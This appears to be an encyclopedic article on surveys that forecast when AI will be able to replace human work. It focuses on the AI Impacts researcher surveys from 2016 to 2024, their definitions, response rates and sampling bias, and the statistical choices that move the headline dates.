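# Expert and Community Forecasts of When AI Will Replace Intellectual Work

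## What is being forecast, and how an opinion becomes a date

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will replace intellectual work estimate the year by which machines will be able to do, or will actually do, the work that people now do mostly with their heads. Nobody can measure that year in advance, so researchers ask people what they expect and turn the answers into a date. Since 2016 they have asked thousands of people: published AI researchers, economists, people with good forecasting records, staff of AI companies, and people who work on AI risk.

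The resulting dates range from 2030 to 2098. The 2030 date comes from a group of forecasters in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in the field. Epoch AI describes the group as junior AI professionals, and half of them expected "high-level machine intelligence" by that year. The 2098 date comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveyed published AI researchers four times between 2016 and 2024. In the latest round, researchers gave an even chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

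Much of the gap between the two dates comes from which event the forecasters had in mind, how they had to express their uncertainty, and who took part. Headlines leave out these details, so both dates can look like answers to the question of when AI will take over work.

### Five events that pass for one

"AI replaces intellectual work", such as a structural engineer's checks of old buildings, can mean at least five things, and some are much harder to achieve than others.

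| Event, from easiest to hardest | What it would mean for the engineer |
|---|---|
| AI does most coding | AI writes the scripts that run her calculations |
| AI does all non-physical work | AI also does the calculations, drawings, reports and calls with clients |
| Machines can do every task | A robot can also climb into the roof and test the beam, for less than she charges |
| Machines could take over every occupation | Machines could do her whole job, and everyone else's, better and more cheaply |
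| Machines actually replace workers | Her firm stops employing engineers |

Even the easiest of these needs a qualifier, since whether AI "does most coding" depends on whose code one counts. The second row is intellectual work in the ordinary sense. The AI Impacts questions cover much more, because "every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house and folding laundry. Someone who thinks that software will master office work in five years and that robots will need another thirty should give AI Impacts a late date. A reader interested in office work will then mistake that date for scepticism about software.

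The first four rows can all be read as *feasibility*, the point at which machines could do the work, while the last row is *adoption*, the point at which they do it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the first existence of a capability, its deployment in products and workplaces, and the start of measurable effects on society in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

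Widespread adoption can come long after a technology becomes feasible. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first took up electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this analogy fully applies to AI. Software spreads over the internet almost at once, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a capable enough AI might help with its own introduction. Law and habit can still slow adoption. If a building authority requires a human signature, for example, an engineer keeps her job for some time after a machine could do it.

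Most newspaper stories use the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which has no agreed meaning. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions in current use. They include OpenAI's, which is based on "most economically valuable work", and a stricter one that requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI could easily meet the first definition ten years before the second, so an AGI date is almost useless without its definition.

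### The wording of the two main questions

AI Impacts avoids the term AGI and asks about two events that it defines itself. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the wording that respondents saw. One event is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. The most important instruction is "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents are also told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which makes the answer a *conditional forecast*, one that applies only if a stated condition is met. A respondent who expects a great war or a worldwide ban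 on AI research has to set that expectation aside.

The definition is demanding. It requires machines to do "every" task, so a single task they can't do delays the date, even if they can do all the others. It also requires them to work "more cheaply", so a machine that does an engineer's work perfectly at ten times her fee doesn't qualify.

*Full automation of labor* (FAOL) concerns occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", with the same exception for cases such as jury service and the same wording about feasibility and adoption. FAOL arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable". AI Impacts explains that this requires only that someone could build such machines for every job, not that anyone has built them. The FAOL question does not repeat the assumption that science continues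 undisturbed.

FAOL is below HLMI in the table because respondents date it much later, and there is no settled explanation for the gap. Logically, the two dates should be close together, because if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues also write that HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to put it within reach.

The text of the FAOL question excludes economic deployment from the definition, but Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring deployment as well as capability. The phrase "full automation of labor" suggests this to someone who hasn't read the question. Grace and colleagues concede that some respondents may have made the same mistake and answered a question about adoption instead.

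Surveys also define HLMI differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports an earlier poll, used the label for machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). This definition covers most professions instead of every task, compares machines with a typical worker, and has no condition about cost. A trend line from that poll to the later AI Impacts surveys would therefore connect dates for different events.

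### From a belief to a few points on a curve

Even a respondent who understands the question has a spread of possible dates in mind rather than a single date, and a good survey tries to record that spread.

The tool for this is a *cumulative distribution*: a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. It starts near zero and can only rise or stay level, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041. Few people could draw such a curve from scratch, so a survey asks for a handful of points on it. Here is an invented forecast with three:

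- 10% by 2030
- 50% by 2045
- 90% by 2080

The *median year* is the year by which a forecast gives the event a 50% chance, here 2045, and it is the date that gets into headlines. The same woman also sees a 10% chance that the event happens by 2030. The two forecasts are consistent because the 50% includes that 10%, plus a 40% chance that the event happens in the fifteen years after 2030. She also leaves a 10% chance that it happens later than 2080 or never.

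An imaginary colleague might give 1% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 99% by 2060. A newspaper would report that the two forecasters agree on 2045, but their probabilities for 2030 differ by a factor of ten, which matters more to a government deciding what to prepare for in the next few years. For this reason, Adamczewski (2024), who reanalyses one round of the AI Impacts data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, asks people to give two points on the curve instead of only the 50% year, which is good advice that hardly anyone follows.

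There are two ways to get the points. With a *fixed-probabilities* question, the survey supplies the probabilities and the respondent supplies the times: in how many years will there be a 10% chance, a 50% chance, a 90% chance? A *fixed-years* question turns this round. For HLMI, AI Impacts asked how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For most other milestones the last figure was 50 years; the 40 began as a mistake in an early round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would match.)

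A perfectly consistent person would give answers that fit the same curve on either form. If the invented forecaster's three points are joined with straight lines, her answers to the fixed-years form in 2026 would be about 26% for 2036, 51% for 2046 and 74% for 2066. Real people don't have a ready-made curve in mind, and a question that starts with "10 years" may make them think differently from one that starts with "10%". AI Impacts therefore gives each form to a random half of its respondents to test whether the form alone changes the answers.

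### From many curves to one year

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how analysts turn each person's three points into a date for the group. They fit a smooth curve to each respondent's points, using a standard family of curves called the gamma distribution. They then average all the curves, year by year, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Respondents never see the curve fitted to their answers. Because two numbers determine the shape of a gamma curve, it can match two points exactly but generally not three, as Adamczewski notes.

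Averaging probabilities instead of years limits the effect of people who answer "never". AI Impacts enters that answer as 100 million years, so in a group of a thousand, a single "never" would push the average date back by 100,000 years. When probabilities are averaged, the same answer has little effect because it is just one curve that stays at zero.

When opinion falls into camps, the headline year from an averaged forecast can depend on a few people in the middle. Suppose fifty of a hundred respondents are certain of 2029 and the other fifty are certain of 2080, a neater split than in any real survey. The average curve jumps to 50% in 2029 and stays there until 2080, so the group's median year is 2029. If one person switches from 2029 to 2080, the median year becomes 2080.

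The early figure in the opening range is another type of measure. It comes from Epoch AI's count of *people*, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, whereas 2098 is the year given a 50% *probability*. In the example just given, a 50% probability in 2050 would not match anyone's belief.

### Whose opinions they are

A survey's *sample* is the set of people whose answers it counts, who stand in for a larger group. The *response rate* is the share of invited people who reply. In its 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%.

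A low response rate biases a survey only when willingness to answer is correlated with opinion. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect HLMI soon and 800 expect it late. If 14% of each group replied, the sample would be small but representative. But if the topic excites the first group, so that 30% of them reply and only 10% of the others do, the survey gets 60 replies from the first group and 80 from the second. The overall response rate is still 14%, but the people who expect HLMI soon now make up more than two fifths of the sample, compared with a fifth of all the researchers. This is *non-response bias*, one form of *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people in a sample differ in opinion from the people they are supposed to represent.

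AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes the usual defences against non-response bias. AI Impacts offered payment and sent many reminders so that it would hear from more than the enthusiasts. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views would have little effect on whether they took part. It also looked up public facts about a sample of those who did not respond. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Such checks can compare respondents with non-respondents by employer, citations or country, but not by opinion, which would be the most useful comparison.

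Selection can also happen before anyone is invited, and reminders can't correct that. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey finds people to invite.

The forecasts come from four kinds of source, which differ in how people come to take part. *Researcher surveys*, such as those of AI Impacts, invite everyone on a list and ask once, so it is at least possible to work out who did not answer. *Standing panels* question the same people repeatedly, which shows whether the average changed because people changed their minds or because new people joined. An example is LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with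 a measured record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions.

Anyone can make predictions on an *open forecasting site*, which scores them once the outcome is known. Scoring requires *resolution criteria*, which are written rules for judging whether and when the event has happened. Rules that a judge can apply tend to describe something narrower than "AI does all the work". On Metaculus, the best known of these sites, the forecast date for general AI was about 2033 in early 2026, under rules that Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet than many common definitions.

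*Communities and companies* are the remaining kind, meaning the AI safety community and the staff and heads of the firms that build AI. They know a great deal about the subject, but a person who expects AI to transform the world within a few years has a stronger reason than most to join an AI company or work on AI risk. Members may therefore have held this belief before they joined, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than the same agreement would be among people picked at random.

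## The AI Impacts surveys of published researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts selects survey respondents by what they have published, regardless of whether they are excited or worried about AI. It has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions. Over that period, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2042, with most of the change occurring in a little over a year.

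### How AI Impacts runs a round

The organisers choose a set of venues where AI researchers publish, look for an email address for everyone who published there in the previous year, and write to each person individually. They don't judge who counts as an expert or rely on colleagues to pass the survey around. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning, a field that publishes mostly at conferences rather than in journals. In 2023 the organisers added a third leading machine learning conference (ICLR), two conferences that cover AI more broadly (AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR).

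The choice of venue could still affect the results. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and found that forecasts differed significantly, in the statistical sense, by conference on every question. Attendees of HLAI, a conference on human-level AI, gave earlier dates and were more confident in them. But they had already shown an interest in the question by attending, whereas NeurIPS and ICML attract anyone who works on machine learning. The choice among general venues seems to matter little, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

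Each researcher receives an advance notice, then an invitation that doesn't mention risk, then many reminders. The early invitations in 2022 got replies from 8% or 9% of people, and reminders roughly doubled that share, according to AI Impacts' methods FAQ. Respondents can claim $50 for about 15 minutes' work, which adds up to around $100,000 for a large round.

They also test the questions. Trial respondents take the survey while talking aloud about what they think each question means and how they arrive at an answer, and the organisers revise the wording accordingly. (The trials have not removed every ambiguity, as the confusion over FAOL shows.)

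The full set of questions would take one person far too long, so each respondent gets a random selection. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people estimated when HLMI would arrive, but only 774 did so for FAOL. Because the allocation is random, the smaller group should hold the same range of opinions as the larger one, but its average is less precise. Each respondent gets only fixed-years or only fixed-probabilities questions, to avoid switching between the two forms.

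Under this design, a question can have only a few hundred answers in a survey of 2,778 people because most of them were not shown it. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, but the small counts have sometimes been misread as evidence that most respondents refused to answer.

### The dates from each round

| Round | Fieldwork | People invited | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
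|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 counted | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Other publications give slightly different years for the same rounds. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, first reported the 2022 result as 37 years away, or 2059, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), which she wrote the day after fieldwork ended. The later journal paper gives 2060.

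The 2016 forecast for FAOL also appears as two different dates, and confusing them is more misleading here. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that round, lists a median answer of 100 years, or 2116, while Grace and colleagues give 2136 as the group forecast. Comparing the 2016 median answer with the 2023 group forecast, also 2116, would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed in seven years.

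Forecasts for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar result from a separate 2019 survey, in which 296 researchers from NeurIPS and ICML gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, with no significant difference from 2016. Because that survey used a new definition, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing the two directly.

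Then, in the fourteen months between the second and third rounds, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. During that time, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and two open letters about the dangers of AI were widely publicized. Researchers may have been reacting to what the new systems could do or to the change in how everyone around them talked about AI, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

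The change is well supported. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds with Yuen's test, which compares averages after setting aside the most extreme answers. Among people given the fixed-probabilities form, a difference in HLMI dates as large as the one they found would occur about once in ten thousand tries if opinion had not changed. For FAOL, the figure was about one in two hundred. The new venues don't explain the shift, because NeurIPS and ICML authors, 58% of the 2023 sample, answered much like the full sample. The form of the question doesn't explain it either, because even the answers to the form that produces later dates put HLMI closer in 2023 than the combined answers to both forms had in 2022.

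Short-range expectations moved far less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a good school history essay, the 50% year moved earlier by one year on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, researchers in the later rounds gave later dates for 15 than the 2016 respondents had, but earlier dates for HLMI. These changes are hard to reconcile, which is a reason not to read the HLMI series as a steady measurement of one belief.

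The 50% year also does not show how much respondents disagree. Grace and colleagues print a sample of individual curves, which spread across the whole century. The uncertainty band around the average was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but only because four times as many people answered. In 2023 respondents as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, two years earlier than the date they gave in 2022.

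### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts published its fourth round in September 2026. Its page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but also lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round.

The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023 and got 2,052 replies. They removed almost a quarter of these because the respondents had been invited by mistake, which left 1,580, as Portfolio reports. If a similar share of the invitations was sent by mistake, the response rate among the intended recipients was still about 10%.

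Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the HLMI date moved five years earlier, to 2042, and the FAOL date moved eighteen years earlier, to 2098. Researchers put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

The five-year shift in the HLMI forecast is less certain than the thirteen-year shift before it, because the response rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, from 15% to 10%. If the researchers who stopped replying were mostly those who expect slow progress, the average forecast would have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind. But opinion moved by more than five years if the missing researchers were mostly busy people at AI companies who expect fast progress.

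Publication took far longer than in earlier rounds. Grace released the first 2022 results within a day. The 2023 results took about three months to appear in a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), and two years to appear in a journal. The 2024 results took twenty-one months to appear in any form. In the meantime, people kept citing the older dates as the latest. The April 2026 review by Sarma and colleagues presents 2047 and 2116 as the results of the most recent large expert survey and cites the 2025 journal paper, which gives readers little indication that the respondents answered in October 2023.

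The published researchers who gave the 2042 date answered in December 2024, before any of the AI systems of 2025 or 2026 came out. Extending the trend can't reliably correct for the delay, because opinion in this series moved in a jump after particular events, not at a steady rate. The date would now be about 2033 if it had kept moving at its latest pace, five years in fourteen months, but still 2042 at the pace of 2016 to 2022. Since AI progressed rapidly in the two years after the survey, an earlier date today seems more likely than a later one, but only a new survey could show how much earlier.

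The sample has a second weakness as a guide to current opinion: it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies. This matters only if they think differently, and some evidence suggests that they do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, some at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and some at universities. The academics were more sceptical that AI progress would become explosive. The group was small and the question was different, though related, but the result suggests that including more company staff would make the survey's forecast earlier.

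Giving company researchers more weight would probably not bring the group's 50% date for HLMI forward by much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they make up 5% of the sample but should make up 15%, and that they give HLMI a 90% chance by 2042. Tripling their weight would raise the whole group's chance for that year from 50% to about 54%. In the 2023 round, the group's curve rose by about two percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047, so four extra points would bring the date forward by about two years. Company researchers would have to form much more than 15% of the field to bring it forward to 2030.

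### What the rounds say about intellectual work

AI Impacts has never asked separately about when machines will be able to do all intellectual work. Its closest question is about one desk job, AI researcher. Just before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could fully take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also name a job they think will be among the last to be automated.

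Respondents in 2023 expected the job of AI researcher to become fully automatable a quarter of a century earlier than respondents in 2022 had, according to a summary by AI Impacts. It was the only one of the four jobs whose expected date had moved earlier since 2016, while the other three had moved later. Researchers in 2023 still expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers and shop assistants before AI researchers. Respondents skipped the question about their own job more often than any other standard question, though 90% of those who saw it answered.

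The date for this occupation could affect all the others, because AI that can do AI research might speed up its own improvement. AI Impacts describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years, then asks how likely the argument is to be broadly correct. The median respondent put the chance at about even in both 2022 and 2023. Respondents also gave a median chance of 20% that global technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of HLMI, and 80% within thirty years. Those two medians have not changed since 2016.

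More recent interviews by Field and colleagues cover the same job. Most participants expected AI agents to turn gradually from assistants into autonomous developers of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Many of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey are intellectual work too. Each respondent estimated when AI could do four of them, so each task has about 250 estimates. A task counts as feasible when a leading, well-funded lab could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to, which is an easier test to meet than having a product on sale. Researchers gave all but six of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a complete payment website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help.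 They also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable mathematical theorems. That order has not held, since AI systems were proving new theorems by 2026.

The survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues gives an idea of how long the last few tasks could delay HLMI. In 2018, their respondents thought that machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for and would be able to do 60% within ten years. They gave an even chance that AI could automate 90% of tasks in 25 years, but 99% only in 50. No one asked researchers for a date for "most intellectual work", but since HLMI requires all paid work, their dates would presumably be well before 2042.

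### Who replies, and whether it changes the dates

Surveys of this size rarely get response rates much above 15%. AI Impacts cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median rate of 26% and suggested a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The 2023 round exceeded that 10%, and the 2024 round only matched it.

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison. They recruited AI researchers in a similar way, mainly to study their attitudes rather than their predictions, and 4% replied. They invited so many people that they still had roughly 4,250 respondents, 53% more than AI Impacts had in 2023. A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct for differences between those who reply and those who don't. AI Impacts, a competitor, makes this point about size and also objects that their report describes no attempt to reduce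 or measure non-response bias, that they did not choose the survey population transparently, and that they apparently threw out 20% of the completed questionnaires.

With a response rate of 15%, the respondents could easily differ in this way from the other 85%. Critics suspect that most respondents are researchers who worry about AI. The project has links to the AI safety community, and its funders for the 2022 and 2023 rounds included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on AI risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected the 2023 round with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to human survival. In the same article, Thomas Dietterich, a researcher invited to take the survey, objected to the framing of the questions.

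The organisers have looked into this suspicion. Of the people who began the 2023 survey, 95% finished it, so few can have left because they found its questions about catastrophe silly. This argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. The organisers also tried different logos on the 2022 invitations, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. The logos made no consistent difference to the response, though AI Impacts admits that this was not a careful experiment. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer on risk as everyone else.

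All these checks concern the answers about risk. They are good evidence that those answers did not come mainly from alarmed researchers. The forecast dates need separate checks, because a person can expect HLMI early without being alarmed.

The disguised invitation, for example, does not mention risk, but it describes the survey as being about "the future of AI progress", which is also the subject of the date questions. Researchers who think the field is advancing quickly may well find that topic more appealing than those who think it has stalled.

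Comparing respondents with non-respondents is also more useful for some questions than for others. Women replied at 66% of the average rate in 2023. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so their lower response rate distorts the answers about AI's impact, but only slightly, because they made up about a tenth of the people invited. This difference in response rates is no reason to think the forecast dates are too early or too late.

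People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and in 2016, 2022 and 2023 they expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America. Their underrepresentation therefore makes the survey's date later, which is the opposite of the bias critics suspect. The shortage of company researchers has the same effect if they too expect HLMI sooner.

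Grace and colleagues also report that only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. These are the people most likely to have joined because the question fascinates them. Even if every one of them had been certain of HLMI by 2047, the remaining respondents would still have given it a 46% chance by that year, and excluding the 7.6% would push the group's date back by only two or three years.

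Self-selection might extend to people with a milder interest. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked the critics how large they thought the bias was. As an example, he supposed that researchers who worry about risk were three times as likely to answer as those who don't.

The same supposition can be applied to the dates. Suppose one camp of researchers gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2042 and the other gives it 30%. For the sample to average 50%, 40% of respondents must come from the first camp. If members of that camp were three times as likely to reply, they would make up only 18% of all researchers, and the true average for 2042 would be 39%. If that average rose two percentage points a year, the median date would be five or six years later, in the late 2040s. A threefold difference in willingness to reply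 is large, and correcting for it would cancel the whole shift between the last two rounds, but it would not move the date to the end of the century.

A better test would be fairly cheap. Another participant in the forum discussion suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers instead of all of them and offering each $100. AI Impacts has similarly proposed paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. If the higher fee doubled the response rate and the forecast dates stayed the same, reluctance to answer would have little to do with opinion. If the dates became later, the usual sample would contain too many enthusiasts, and the size of the change would give a first estimate of the bias.

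### Experts on AI who are not experts on forecasting

Researchers may know how to build AI without knowing how to predict its progress, an objection that would remain even if the sample were perfect. Grace and colleagues largely accept it. They cite research in which subject experts forecast badly, and they see signs of the same weakness in their own data. Respondents give such different dates that most of them must be far from the truth, and small changes in wording change the answers a lot.

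Their defence is that an average can be more accurate than the individual forecasts in it. When many people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel out. But this works only for errors that differ from person to person. AI researchers read the same papers and use the same models, and after the events of late 2022 and 2023 their average date moved by thirteen years. If a single year's news can move the whole group that far, its members probably share many errors that averaging can't remove.

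AI Impacts recommends treating the dates as rough estimates, and argues that guesses by well-informed people are still better than the unspoken guesses that governments would otherwise base their policies on. That is a fair case for asking researchers, though "well-informed" needs some qualification. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, which is reassuring about self-selection but also means that few of the people behind the 2047 date had studied the question closely.

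## Why one set of survey answers gives several headline years

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date for HLMI by fitting a curve to each person's answers in the 2023 survey and averaging the curves. No respondent gave that year as an answer. It calculated 2116 for FAOL in the same way. Adamczewski started from the same answers, made different but defensible choices, and got 2073 for the two questions together. He also published his code, so anyone can change a setting and see how far the date moves.

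### The raw answers

These are the median answers from the two halves of the sample. The first three rows come from the fixed-probabilities form and the last three from the fixed-years form:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
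| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The two forms of the question produced different forecasts for HLMI. Respondents asked for a year put the 50% chance 20 years away, in 2043. Those asked for a probability gave only 30% for 2043 and did not reach 50% until 2063. AI Impacts assigned the forms at random, so the wording must account for most of the difference.

For FAOL, "70 years" and "10% within 50 years" are closer than they sound, because both groups thought FAOL unlikely within 50 years. The half who named years put a 10% chance at 40 years and a 50% chance at 70, and a straight line between those points gives about 23% at 50 years. The other half gave a 10% chance at 50 years.

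Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years form produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. When they fitted curves to the 2023 answers and averaged them, HLMI was 34 years away on the fixed-years form and 17 on the other, which means 2057 and 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The effect is just as strong for an ordinary job such as shop assistant. On the fixed-years form, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace shop assistants by 2043, while on the other form about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by that year or earlier.

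It is unclear why the form matters so much. One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities form presupposes that the event's probability will reach 90% at some point, so respondents who doubt this have to type "never" into a box meant for a number. On the fixed-years form they can write 0%, as at least half of respondents did for FAOL within ten years.

### Fitting a curve to three points

One half of the respondents answered in years and the other in percentages, so their answers can't be averaged directly. AI Impacts instead fits the gamma curves to them, after removing answers that make no sense, such as probabilities that fall as time passes. In 2023, 206 respondents made that mistake.

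A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can miss one of a person's three points by a long way. For example, a hypothetical researcher might think that today's methods will either succeed soon or have to be replaced by something nobody has thought of yet. She gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20, and 90% only within 200. The only gamma curve that passes through her first two points reaches 90% after 35 years.

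AI Impacts' software therefore picks the curve with the smallest squared gaps between its probabilities and hers. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the curve goes through two of the three points exactly and ignores the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One real respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The gap is only about ten percentage points, but odds of 9 to 1 have become thousands to one, so the curve implies far more certainty than the respondent stated.

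He refitted the data with a rule that penalises such misses properly, and then with flexible curves that pass through all three points. The group's forecast barely changed either time. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones matter so little.

A fitted gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, whatever the respondent believes about the distant future. The flexible curves probably do too, so switching to them may not remove this assumption. A former AI Impacts employee makes this point in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned with AI risk write, and also notes that the fixed-years form covers at most the next 50 years. For FAOL, that meant no questions about years after 2073, when the median respondent on that form was still at 10%. For most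 of those respondents, the year in which their curve crosses 50% is determined by the curve's formula rather than by anything they said. The 2116 date depends partly on such crossings, so it deserves much less trust than 2047.

### Combining the curves

To combine a group's curves, analysts can either combine everyone's probabilities for each year or combine everyone's years for each probability.

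Averaging years works badly because a date can be arbitrarily late but can't be earlier than today. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, where people could pick any year up to 5000, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081. In the 2023 data on FAOL, the mean number of years to a 50% chance is 784,000. About three "never" answers among just under 400 people are enough to produce that mean, because "never" is entered as 100 million years.

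AI Impacts averages probabilities instead. Adamczewski takes the median, which gives the same curve in either direction, and he says that this convenience is his only reason for choosing it. The two methods diverge when opinion is split. Here are five invented researchers and the chance each gives FAOL by four dates:

| Researcher | 2040 | 2060 | 2080 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
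| B | 20% | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| C | 2% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| D | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| **Mean** | 16% | 34% | 50% | 59% |
| **Median** | 2% | 20% | 60% | 90% |

The median row is C's forecast. The mean also reflects A's confidence in an early date and E's doubt, so it starts rising sooner and then flattens out. With straight lines drawn between the dates, the mean reaches 20% in 2044 and the median in 2060, but they reach 50% only about six years apart. By 2100 the median is at 90%, while the mean is still below 60%.

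Real opinion on FAOL is split in much this way. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of forecasts near 0% and another near 100%. The HLMI forecasts are also lopsided, but they don't form two clusters.

The mean seems the better choice for someone who has to prepare for an early arrival. A median of 2% for 2040 would hide that one researcher in five thinks the event more likely than not by then. The median also makes the group look more certain than it is, because it ignores how extreme the views on either side of the middle are. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

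He also considers the *geometric mean of odds*, which some researchers recommend for combining probabilities. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance (odds of 1 to 99) and another gives 10% (odds of 1 to 9), multiplying the two odds, taking the square root and converting the result back into a probability gives about 3.2%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, the result falls to about 1.0%, while the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. The geometric mean therefore gives extreme forecasts near zero more weight, which helps if forecasters mean them and does harm if they are overconfident.

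The geometric mean breaks down with these data because a single 0% makes the whole product zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%. An analyst could replace every answer below 1% with 1% and every answer above 99% with 99%, but the result would then depend largely on the choice of limits. Adamczewski tried various limits and found that, for both HLMI and FAOL, AI Impacts' ordinary average comes out about where the geometric mean would if every forecast below 10% counted as 10% and every forecast above 90% as 90%. He considers those limits extreme, since one form of the survey asks people specifically for their 10% and 90% dates.

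### Which choices move the date

The results of the two approaches are:

| Questions and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI only, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, where Grace and colleagues have 2116. The 2843 date shows what happens when fitted curves run far past anything the survey asked about.)

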